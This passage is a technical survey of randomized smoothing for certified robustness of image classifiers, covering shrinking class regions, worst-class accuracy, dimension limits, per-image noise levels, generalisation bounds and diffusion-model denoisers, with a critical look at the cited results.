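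Noise training makes the vote slightly worse here. If the base classifier kept its boundaries halfway between the images, the dog would win its vote up to $\sigma=0.74$. The noise-trained classifier gives the dog a narrower region because there are two cats. This makes it more accurate on noisy copies overall, but the dog starts losing its vote at a smaller $\sigma$.

With one cat removed, the smoothed classifier never makes a mistake. The best boundary is halfway between the two remaining images at every noise level, and more than half of each image's noisy copies are classified correctly. More noise shrinks this majority but doesn't change the prediction. This is an example of the result that smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged. Smoothing changes predictions when boundaries curve or when the noisy copies are split among several regions.

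### How a decision region shrinks

Mohapatra and colleagues study the effect of curved boundaries using a base classifier that assigns a ball of radius 1 to class 1 and everything else to class 2. Because the ball's surface curves, fewer than half of the noisy copies of a point on the surface land inside the ball. In three dimensions with $\sigma=0.5$, only 30% do. Class 1 therefore loses the vote at the surface, and the smoothed classifier's boundary lies further inside the ball, where the votes are equal.

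| Noise level, three dimensions | Radius of class 1 after smoothing | Volume left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 32% |
| above 0.65 | none | 0% |

The centre of the ball is the last point to go, because class 1 gets its largest share of votes there. The region vanishes when fewer than half of the centre's noisy copies stay inside the ball. For a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions, this happens at

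$$\sigma_{\text{van}}=\frac{R}{\sqrt{m_d}}\approx\frac{R}{\sqrt d},$$

where $m_d$ is the median of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which describes the squared length of the noise divided by $\sigma^2$. A ball of radius 1 vanishes at about 0.65 in three dimensions, 0.14 in fifty and 0.018 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. With ten classes, a class can win with little more than 10% of the votes, but this hardly helps in 3,072 dimensions. The share of noise staying inside the ball falls from 50% to 10% when $\sigma$ rises by less than 2%.

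Regions that extend forever in one direction can shrink too. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that smoothing moves the tip of a cone-shaped region inward by a distance proportional to $\sigma$. With two classes, this happens to every cone narrower than a half-space. Neighbouring classes gain the lost space, so smoothing tends to favour classes that surround others.

Shrinking also limits how much extra noise can increase the certified radius. At the centre of the ball, the radius first grows with $\sigma$ and then falls to zero as the region vanishes. Mohapatra and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where ACR rose from 0.28 at $\sigma=0.12$ to 0.51 at $\sigma=0.5$, then fell to 0.32 at $\sigma=3.0$. The mean radius of correctly classified images kept growing, from 0.34 to 1.80, but the number of such images kept falling.

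The ball is a poor model of a whole class in a noise-trained network. All valid images fit inside a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$, so a class confined to that ball could not have a majority at any input once $\sigma$ passed about 0.5. Mohapatra and colleagues derive a looser limit of 0.71 and conclude that such a class cannot be certified beyond it. But noise-trained networks give the correct class a certifiable majority on about half of CIFAR-10 test images at $\sigma=1.0$, so their class regions must extend far beyond the valid images, into the space where the noisy training images lie. The argument is more convincing for small, isolated regions, which no smoothed classifier can represent at high noise levels. This restriction also affects how closely a smoothed classifier can fit its training data.

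### Unequal losses across classes

If smoothing shrinks some regions more than others, some classes should lose more accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst and best CIFAR-10 classes, using the same noise level for training and smoothing.

| Noise level | Worst class | Best class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 78% | 96% | 18 points |
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 25.6 points |
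| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 33.8 points |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 39.5 points |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 52.0 points |
| 2.0 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 47.8 points |

Cats were the worst class at both $\sigma=0.12$ and $\sigma=1.0$. A classifier can therefore have an overall accuracy near 50% and still get one class wrong almost every time.

These results show that the losses are unequal, but not that shrinking regions cause the inequality. Noise may instead hide a cat's features more than a ship's. To rule out noise training as the cause, Mohapatra and colleagues also smoothed networks trained without noise. At $\sigma=0.5$ on CIFAR-10, one class had an accuracy of 98% and at least three-quarters of the classes had 0%. This would happen if most regions had vanished, but also if the network assigned unfamiliar inputs to one class by default.

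Mohapatra and colleagues also tried training with more noise draws per image. At $\sigma=0.25$, going from one draw to ten raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68% and on the best from 90% to 92%. With 50 draws, accuracy on the worst class fell to 48%, and at $\sigma=0.5$ it fell to 0%. They take this as evidence of a fundamental problem with noise training. An optimisation failure seems more likely, because extra draws don't change the objective.

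Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tried to reduce the inequality by changing the training. They recorded how often the smoothed classifier confused each pair of classes and gave extra weight to the confusions that contributed most to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these confusion rates. They fine-tuned existing networks for ten passes through the data. Their results for the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues at $\sigma=0.5$ are below.

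| L2 radius | Overall, before | Overall, after | Worst class, before | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 59.4% | 59.8% | 36% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 54.6% | 54.6% | 26% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 41.2% | 14% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 23.4% | 23.6% | 2% | 4% |

The worst class improved with almost no change in overall certified accuracy, which suggests that the noise level alone does not determine the inequality between classes. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Jin and colleagues tested only 50 images per class, so the six-point gain at radius 0.12 amounts to three images. Gains at the other noise levels and on networks trained with SmoothAdv make it less likely that the improvement is due to chance.

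On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images, worst-class accuracy at radius zero rose from 26% to 32% after fine-tuning. This result is weaker because the worst class was chosen by its performance before fine-tuning and then followed afterwards. A class chosen for a low score will often score higher on a second measurement even if nothing has improved.

### What the dimension results cover

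The L2 radius formula does not contain the number of dimensions, because its proof uses only the part of the noise that points along the perturbation. Dimension still affects the radius indirectly, because it affects how well the base classifier can recognise noisy images and therefore changes $p_A$.

Other norms behave differently. The Lp norm of a perturbation is $\|\delta\|_p=(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which gives L2 distance at $p=2$ and approaches L-infinity distance as $p$ grows. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution for every number in the image. They prove that the largest Lp radius that the vote shares can certify is at most

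$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2\,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right)$$

when $p_A\ge 1/2$. At $p=2$, the dimension drops out. For $p>2$ the limit shrinks as $d$ grows, and for L-infinity it shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$.

The proof uses a classifier that adds up all $d$ numbers in the image and compares the total with thresholds. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each number partly cancels in the total, leaving a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt d$. An attacker who raises every number by $\varepsilon$ raises the total by $\varepsilon d$. So raising each number by only $\sigma/\sqrt d$ shifts the total by one standard deviation.

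For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the limit on the L-infinity radius is about 5 brightness levels out of 255. Gaussian smoothing certifies about 3 levels, found by dividing its L2 radius by $\sqrt d$. Another noise distribution with the same standard deviation and vote shares could increase that radius, but would not double it. Some distributions would do much worse. Kumar and colleagues show that uniform noise at $\sigma=0.5$ cannot certify even an L2 radius above about 0.03 on CIFAR-10, so whether the radius shrinks with dimension depends on the noise as well as the norm.

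In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_{\infty}$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) remove the assumption that the noise is independent. They consider noise that certifies a fixed Lp radius for every base classifier whenever the leading class is far enough ahead. For $p>2$, they prove that the variance of this noise must grow at least in proportion to $d^{1-2/p}$ on at least 99% of the image's $d$ pixel values. For L-infinity, the variance must grow at least in proportion to $d$, so the standard deviation must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

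The theorem from Blum and colleagues is much more restrictive for large images. For an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and a lead of 50 percentage points, it requires noise with a typical standard deviation of at least 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. They conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the image as the dimension grows. Like the limit from Kumar and colleagues, the theorem applies only to certificates that must work for every base classifier with the same votes. A certificate that used more information about a particular network could do better.

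Cohen and colleagues argue that images tolerate more noise at higher resolution. In their example, with noise at $\sigma=0.5$, a hummingbird is easy to recognise at 224 by 224 pixels but not at 56 by 56. By their averaging argument, doubling an image's width and height lets a classifier tolerate twice the noise, which doubles the L2 radius. The number of dimensions $d$ quadruples, so $\sqrt d$ also doubles, and the L-infinity radius, which is the L2 radius divided by $\sqrt d$, stays the same. More pixels of the same scene therefore need not make an L-infinity certificate worse, because the noise the classifier can tolerate grows as fast as the noise the certificate requires.

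The data fit this argument. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed ordinary networks at $\sigma=0.12$, accuracy on the median class was 15% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. But the networks and photographs also differed, so resolution may explain only part of the gap.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

Smoothing has to use one noise level for every image, although some images stay recognisable under much more noise than others. Trying several levels on each image and keeping the one with the largest certified radius invalidates the certificate, because the attacker's altered image may get a different level.

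As a one-dimensional example of the failure, suppose the base classifier returns class A between $-1$ and 1 and class B everywhere else, and the allowed noise levels are 0.5 and 2.

| Input | Radius at $\sigma=0.5$ | Radius at $\sigma=2$ | Level chosen | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 for A | 0.60 for B | 0.5 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.50 for A | 0.65 for B | 2 | B |

The procedure certifies class A at input 0 within a radius of 0.85, but its prediction changes at a distance of 0.5 or less. Each radius in the table is correct for a classifier that uses the same noise level everywhere. The procedure switches between two such classifiers, and neither certificate covers the switch.

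Sun and colleagues explain that earlier repairs had drawbacks. Some methods store a region around each test image and reuse its noise level for later images in that region, so their answers depend on which images came before. A method from 2022 has a valid certificate but can vary the noise only slightly. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adds that choosing a noise level for each input also suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Despite the similar name, that paper's method is different from Sun and colleagues' Dual Randomized Smoothing.

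Sun and colleagues restore the guarantee by certifying the choice of noise level as well as the predicted class. Within the smaller of the two certified radii, every altered image gets the same noise level as the original, so the switch in the example cannot happen.

Sun and colleagues use a fixed noise level to smooth the network that chooses the level for each image. This fixed level is at least as high as any the network can choose, which makes the network's own certificate less likely to limit the final radius. To train the network, they estimate each image's certified radius at every allowed level using 100 noisy copies. The training targets give more weight to levels with larger radii, so the network is penalised only slightly for choosing a level nearly as good as the best one.

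The table gives their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10. All the systems use a pretrained denoiser, so their clean accuracies are not comparable with those from noise training. Multiscale is a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify each image.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma=0.25$ | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% |
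| Fixed $\sigma=0.5$ | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 0% |
| Fixed $\sigma=1.0$ | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 4.9% |
| Dual, same classifier | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 6.7% |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 5.3% |

With the same classifier, Dual Randomized Smoothing is 20 points more accurate on clean images than fixed smoothing at $\sigma=1.0$, and it can still certify some images at radius 2.0. This gives a single system a wider useful range, but at each radius in the table, one of the fixed levels does better. Fine-tuning improves the method's results at every radius shown, but clean accuracy remains 16 points below that of fixed smoothing at $\sigma=0.25$.

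This design can be expected to lower clean accuracy somewhat. The network that chooses the noise level learns to favour large radii, so it may choose more noise than is best for clean accuracy. An image also counts as certified only if both the choice of noise level and the predicted class get a clear majority.

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned version has a clean accuracy of 74.0%, against 75.0% for Multiscale, and certifies more images at radius 1.0 (48.0% against 41.0%). But at radius 2.0 it certifies 17.0%, compared with 25.2% for Multiscale and 24.0% for fixed smoothing at $\sigma=1.0$.

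## The gap between training and test accuracy after noise training

In the available measurements, clean training and test accuracy both fall as the noise level rises, but training accuracy falls further, so the gap between them shrinks. This suggests that smoothing lowers clean test accuracy because the network fits its training images less well, rather than because it generalises less well to new images.

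### Measurements on four datasets

Gao and colleagues measured training and test accuracy in the same study that separated noise training from smoothing. They used a small four-layer network for MNIST and deeper networks for GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and smoothed each network at its training noise level. On all four datasets, the gap between the two accuracies narrowed as the noise level rose. In at least one case, test accuracy exceeded training accuracy.

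The paper plots training and test accuracy but does not calculate the gap between them at each noise level, so the results show the gap's direction more clearly than its size. Its experiments attacked only the test images, so they do not measure the gap under attack.

A smaller gap makes training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, but it is not an improvement in itself, as the hypothetical models A and B showed.

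### Which labellings survive the noise

Gao and colleagues explain the shrinking gap by arguing that noise reduces the number of ways a classifier can label its training images. They assume a network flexible enough to give the images in a training set $Q$ any combination of labels. This assumption is realistic, since ordinary networks can memorise even random labels.

Call one such combination a *labelling*, $h$. Its noise-augmented version replaces each image's label with the result of a weighted vote among all the training images. For Gaussian noise, this is

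$$h_\sigma(x)=\arg\max_y \sum_{x'\in Q:\;h(x')=y} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the weighted vote for each image, its own label has weight 1, and the labels of the other images have weights that shrink with their distance from it. The noise-augmented hypothesis class is the set of all labellings that these votes can produce.

Gao and colleagues prove that any training set of three or more images has a threshold noise level. Below the threshold, every labelling survives, because each image's own vote outweighs all the others combined. Above it, at least one labelling becomes *unrealisable*, meaning that no choice of $h$ produces it. For Gaussian noise, the threshold is the lowest $\sigma$ at which some training image $x$ satisfies

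$$\sum_{x'\in Q,\;x'\neq x}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=1.$$

If the other images can outvote an image, the vote cannot produce every possible labelling. Suppose that image is labelled "dog" and all the others "cat". The vote changes only the "dog" label, so every image ends up labelled "cat", which is also the result when every image is labelled "cat" from the start. Because there are finitely many labellings and two of them give the same result, there is at least one labelling that the vote can never produce.

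Gao and colleagues conclude in their proof that the labelling with one dog is the one that disappears. That doesn't always follow, because the vote can sometimes produce that labelling from a different one, but the theorem still holds by the counting argument.

### Counting labellings

The count falls in the earlier example of a cat at $-1$, a dog at 0 and a cat at 1. With two classes, there are eight ways to label the three images. Once $\sigma$ exceeds 0.85, the outer images outvote the middle one if both disagree with it, which rules out cat-dog-cat and dog-cat-dog. The noise-trained classifier stopped returning "dog" at the same level. Above 1.25, an outer image is also outvoted if both other images disagree with it, so only all-cat and all-dog remain.

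Having fewer labellings to choose from makes learning easier. If a learner chooses from a finite set $H$ of classifiers, one of which is always correct, then the number of examples it needs is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\eta}\right\rceil$$

for an error rate of at most $\eta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table applies this bound to ten such trios, placed so far apart that they do not affect one another, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

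| Noise level | Labellings per trio | Labellings of all 30 images | Examples needed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | 8 | about 1.1 billion | 238 |
| 0.85 to 1.25 | 6 | about 60 million | 210 |
| Above 1.25 | 2 | 1,024 | 100 |

Whether the learner benefits depends on the true labels. If every trio is cat-cat-dog, the true labelling survives up to 1.25, and between 0.85 and 1.25 the bound falls by 28 examples with no loss of accuracy. If every trio is cat-dog-cat, the best surviving labelling above 0.85 mislabels one image in three, however many examples the learner sees.

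Gao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. *Approximation error* is the error of the best classifier available to the learner, and *estimation error* is the extra error from picking a worse one because the data are limited. More noise can reduce estimation error by leaving the learner fewer classifiers to choose from, but it increases approximation error if it rules out the correct labelling.

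### Whether the theorem explains the measurements

The theorem is correct, but it probably does not explain why the gap shrinks in real networks. Gao and colleagues apply the bound to examples drawn from the training images, so it doesn't cover new images. The bound is also very loose in this setting. After 100 random draws from the 30 images above, a learner that only memorised labels would already know roughly 97% of the labels.

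The threshold is also probably too high to matter for most CIFAR-10 images. An image keeps its own label if each of the other 49,999 training images is more than $4.65\sigma$ away. At $\sigma=1.0$, that distance is 4.65, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 21 brightness levels. Two random CIFAR-10 images are typically about 16 apart, judging by the dataset's standard deviation of about 0.2. Some near-duplicates will be much closer, but they only rule out labellings that give almost identical images different labels.

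The weighted vote is also what a network with unlimited capacity and training would learn from noise training, so such a network could memorise nearly all the CIFAR-10 training labels at $\sigma=1.0$. Real networks clearly do not memorise that many. Their clean test accuracy at that noise level is only about 50%, so if the gap between their training and test accuracy is smaller than an ordinary network's gap of about 10 points, their training accuracy must be below about 60%.

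A more likely explanation is that real networks have limited capacity and training time. In noise training, the network is trained on a different noisy copy of each image on every pass, so it can't memorise one fixed set of inputs. It has to learn a rule that works across a wide range of noisy copies of each image, which is much harder than memorising.

Gao and colleagues use the gap between training and test accuracy as a proxy for estimation error, but the two can differ. A badly trained network can be equally inaccurate on training and test images. Its gap is then zero, but its estimation error is large if a much better network of the same design exists.

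### Random labels

Gao and colleagues tested memorisation directly by giving every MNIST training and test image a random label from 0 to 9, so a network could do well on the training set only by memorising it. They trained for 200 passes at each noise level and repeated the experiment 30 times with new labels.

When trained on random labels without noise, the network reached 100% training accuracy every time. As the training noise level rose, training accuracy fell steadily, and smoothing reduced it further. Test accuracy stayed near 10%, as it must with random labels.

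The gap started at about 90 points and shrank entirely because training accuracy fell. This is good evidence that noise training makes memorisation harder, but it doesn't show that the network learns anything more useful instead, since random labels leave nothing useful to learn. The experiment also can't show whether the network is unable to represent a labelling or would have learned it with more training.

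### Noise as a regulariser

Making memorisation harder can improve test accuracy if a network would otherwise overfit. A *regulariser* is any change to training that discourages overly complicated solutions, and noise acts as one. The effect is easiest to see in a linear model that predicts a number $y$ from an input $x$ using weights $w$. With Gaussian noise on the input, its average squared error is

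$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(w\cdot(x+z)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\|w\|^2.$$

Training this model on noisy inputs is therefore the same as training it on clean inputs with a penalty on large weights. The penalty favours predictions that change gradually with the input. A moderate penalty can reduce overfitting, but a large one stops the model from fitting real patterns. This equivalence is not exact for deep networks, especially when the noise is as large as in smoothing.

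Whether smoothing can reduce error on ordinary inputs may depend on the task. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that predict a vehicle's path from its recent movements. Because the output is a path, they averaged the predictions from 20 noisy copies instead of taking a majority vote. They added the noise either to the vehicle's recorded positions or to control inputs such as acceleration.

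The experiments used two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on driving-simulator data (L-GAP) and recordings from German roundabouts (rounD). The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions when nobody attacks the model.

| Model and dataset | Without smoothing | Best smoothed result |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 m | 0.494 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 m | 1.164 m |
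| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 m | 0.471 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 m | 0.300 m |

Error fell by 8% in one case, barely changed in two and more than doubled in the last. Smoothing reduced error in only 3 of 36 results across all models, datasets and noise settings.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing may act as a regulariser that protects against overfitting, citing a 1995 paper by Bishop on the equivalence between training with noise and a regularisation penalty. But the 8% improvement came from a model trained without noise and smoothed only when making predictions. Training the same model with the same kind and level of noise gave an error of 0.647 m, which was worse than no smoothing. Averaging several predictions may have helped for the same reason that combining several models often does. The study doesn't report training error, so we can't tell whether the generalisation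 gap changed.

### Bounds for smoothed classifiers

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error on new data, calculated from the training data. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) listed the generalisation gap of smoothed classifiers as future work. Two papers from 2025 address it with *PAC-Bayes* theory. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) explains that this theory gives guarantees for networks drawn at random from a learned distribution.

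The theory compares two distributions over network weights, a *prior* that must not depend on the training data and a *posterior* that can. The posterior is often the trained weights plus Gaussian noise. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how much the training data changed the distribution. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the weights have to move far from the prior to fit the data.

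Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, add Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ to both the weights and the image, then take a majority vote over both. Their classifier therefore differs from ordinary smoothing, which keeps the weights fixed. For $m$ training images, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

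$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training margin error}+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}.$$

The training margin error is stricter than ordinary training error because a vote counts for the correct class only if that class's score leads by more than a margin $\gamma$.

With a prior centred on zero, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by $2\sigma^2$, so more noise tightens the bound. But the proof also requires that, at least half the time, the noise changes the network's scores by less than $\gamma/8$ on every input. The largest noise level that meets this condition depends on each layer's *spectral norm*, the most the layer can stretch any input. Noise that barely affects the scores also barely affects the votes, so the theorem covers only noise too weak for smoothing to make much difference.

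### How the certified radius enters

Jin, Yi and Huang then extend the bound to perturbed images. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares over random weights and noisy images, their certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\!\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)}.$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this gives 0.51. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives 0.64 and would also be valid here, because the random weights do not depend on the image.

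The extended theorem limits the share of new images that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation within *that image's own* certified radius. By definition, no such perturbation changes the prediction, so this share equals the clean error. Even an image with a certified radius of 0.001 counts as a success if the classifier labels it correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't bound certified accuracy, because that would require limiting how many new images fall short of a fixed radius such as 0.5.

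### Whether the bounds are informative

Neither 2025 paper gives a numerical value for its bound in its main results, but a rough calculation is possible for the small MNIST network that Jin, Yi and Huang trained, which has four layers of weights and 32 units in each hidden layer. Even with the largest margin such a network could have and the smallest possible sum of squared weights for its spectral norms, the KL divergence is at least 230 million. With 60,000 training images, the second term of the bound is then at least about 250. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't restrict the network's error rate.

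Jin, Yi and Huang used the bound to change training. They reasoned that smaller spectral norms would allow more noise, giving both a tighter bound and a larger certified radius. Because calculating spectral norms repeatedly takes a lot of computation, they penalised a related quantity instead. They removed the network's non-linear steps to treat it as linear, measured how strongly its outputs correlate when the input is noisy, and added the sum of the absolute correlations to the noise-training loss.

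The penalty reduced the spectral norms on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. It added about 3% to training time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. Jin, Yi and Huang report similar accuracy and a modestly larger certified radius on all four datasets. They tested the classifier with random weights, so the results are not directly comparable with those for ordinary smoothing. A larger certified radius on test images also doesn't show that the generalisation gap shrank.

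The other 2025 bound underlies the eigenvalue penalty that Jin and colleagues used to improve accuracy on the worst class. It covers a smoothed classifier with fixed weights and uses random weights only in the proof. Roughly, the bound is

$$\text{worst-class error}\;\le\;\mu\,\lambda_{\max}+\text{a term for network size, weights and data}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of confusion rates on the training set, again with a margin. The factor $\mu$ converts this eigenvalue into a limit on the worst class's error. The certified radius does not appear in the bound.

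Jin and colleagues prove that $\mu$ is at most the square root of the number of classes, or about 3.2 for CIFAR-10. In simulations with random matrices, they found values close to 1. But $\mu$ could be larger for smoothed classifiers, because they often do much worse on some classes than others, while most classes in a random matrix have similar error rates.

The second term is again too large to be useful. Jin and colleagues tested a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, for which the term would be about 80 even with one unit in each layer, $\mu=1$ and a hidden constant of 1. The theorem also assumes a plain feedforward network, but the network they tested has extra connections that skip layers. The evidence for the eigenvalue penalty therefore comes from their experiments, not the bound.

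### A bound on certified error

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) obtained informative bounds. They fixed a radius, drew several networks from the posterior, smoothed each one and measured its certified accuracy on the training images. The certified training error, $\hat e$, is one minus the average certified accuracy.

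If $e$ is the true robust error on new images, averaged over networks from the posterior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$e\;\le\;\max\left\{p:\ \mathrm{kl}(\hat e,p)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}\right\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, and $\mathrm{kl}(\hat e,p)$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $\hat e$ and $p$. In practice, the method also allows for the error from sampling a limited number of networks and noisy copies.

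If the certified training error is 50% on 50,000 images, the KL divergence is 1,000 and $\delta=0.01$, the bound limits the robust error on new images to 60%, ignoring the sampling corrections. A KL divergence of 10,000 raises the limit to 79%. Mustafa and colleagues train networks to keep both the certified training error and the KL divergence low, and report the first bounds below 100% for this kind of worst-case error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

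The method avoids spectral norms because it measures how noisy weights affect certified training error, instead of assuming the worst-case effect. Mustafa and colleagues describe earlier bounds based on products of spectral norms as vacuous for modern networks. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already reported informative bounds, but only for the average error over random perturbations or the error under the worst perturbation in a sampled set. The error may be higher against an attacker who can choose any perturbation.

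The guarantee from Mustafa and colleagues applies to the average over random networks, so it does not directly cover a single noise-trained network with fixed weights. It also bounds the error on new images but does not measure the actual gap between training and test performance, which could be much smaller than the bound allows.

### The missing certified gap

No published work appears to compare certified accuracy on training and test images for standard noise training, or to plot how the two change during training. Cohen and colleagues certify only test images, and comparisons of newer training methods also report test results. Mustafa and colleagues certify training images as part of their bound, but their networks have random weights and a different training objective.

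The clean gap is not a reliable estimate of the certified gap. Suppose that at $\sigma=0.5$, the correct class gets 99% of the votes on every training image and 90% on every test image. Clean accuracy is 100% on both sets, so the clean gap is zero. But the certified radii are 1.16 for training images and 0.64 for test images, so at radius 1.0 certified accuracy is 100% on the training set and zero on the test set. Real vote shares vary from image to image, but a network's predictions under noise could still be more consistent on training images than on test images, even if it classifies both equally accurately.

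Measuring the gap between certified accuracy on training and test images would take little computation. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, certifying a random sample of 500 training images would take about two hours on one graphics card.

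## Pretrained denoisers and extra data

With noise training, one network has to learn both to cope with noise and to tell the classes apart, using only the labelled training images. Alternatively, a separate network can learn to remove the noise, which doesn't require labels, and the classifier can start from weights already trained on a much larger dataset.

### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

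With the denoiser $D$ that Salman and colleagues put in front of an ordinary classifier $f_{\text{clf}}$ in *Denoised Smoothing*, the base classifier becomes

$$f(u)=f_{\text{clf}}(D(u)).$$

Here $u$ is a noisy copy of the image.

The guarantee still holds because the denoiser is part of the base classifier, which can be any function. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, not the attacker's perturbation. If it does this badly, the certified radius shrinks but remains valid. Earlier defences tried to remove adversarial perturbations from images directly, without any guarantee, and stronger attacks broke them.

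Salman and colleagues compared two losses for training the denoiser. The usual one is the squared distance between the denoised image and the original, $\|D(x+z)-x\|^2$. The alternative, which they call the stability loss, is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(F_{\text{clf}}(D(x+z)),\,f_{\text{clf}}(x)\big),$$

where $F_{\text{clf}}$ gives the classifier's probabilities. It penalises the denoiser when the classifier's answer on the denoised image differs from its answer on the clean one. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artefacts in the images but led to higher certified accuracy, since smoothing only requires that the classifier recognise the result.

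The stability loss requires gradients through the classifier. When only the classifier's outputs were available, as with a commercial service, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser using other classifiers and relied on it also working with the target classifier.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Noise training | Denoiser, gradients available | Denoiser, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 59% | 56% | 45% |
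| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 52% | 33% | 31% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 39% | 14% | 12% |

They also certified predictions from the Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai image-recognition services without knowing anything about the underlying models. The denoisers made it possible to certify classifiers that nobody could retrain, but on ImageNet they performed much worse than noise training.

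### Matching a diffusion model to the noise

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Diffusion models are image generators that learn by removing noise. During training, the model receives a mixture of a clean image $x$ and standard Gaussian noise $w$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,w,$$

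and learns to predict the clean image. The *time step* $t$ sets the amount of noise, with $\alpha_t$ falling as $t$ increases.

Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, so its inputs have the form $x+z$. Multiplying such an input by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the image the right scale and leaves noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\sigma$. This matches the diffusion model's noise when $\alpha_t\sigma^2=1-\alpha_t$, or

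$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

The system looks up the time step that satisfies this equation, scales the noisy image and runs the diffusion model at that step.

These diffusion models use brightness values from $-1$ to 1, twice the usual range of 0 to 1, so noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on the usual scale becomes $\sigma=1.0$ on theirs. This gives $\alpha_t=0.5$, and the system multiplies the noisy image by about 0.71. That multiplication is a fixed part of the base classifier, so it doesn't affect the guarantee. A radius computed on the wider scale must be halved to convert it to the usual scale.

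One diffusion model can remove noise at every level, whereas Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each. Training on a range of noise levels also improves the denoising. Carlini and colleagues trained several diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise, then measured how often an ordinary classifier labelled the denoised images correctly.

| Noise levels in the denoiser's training | Tested at 0.25 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
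|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| All three | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| Full diffusion range | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

At $\sigma=0.5$, training denoisers on the full range of noise levels was 12 points better than training them on that level alone. The table also shows that denoisers trained at one level were almost useless at half or double that level.

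### One denoising step or many

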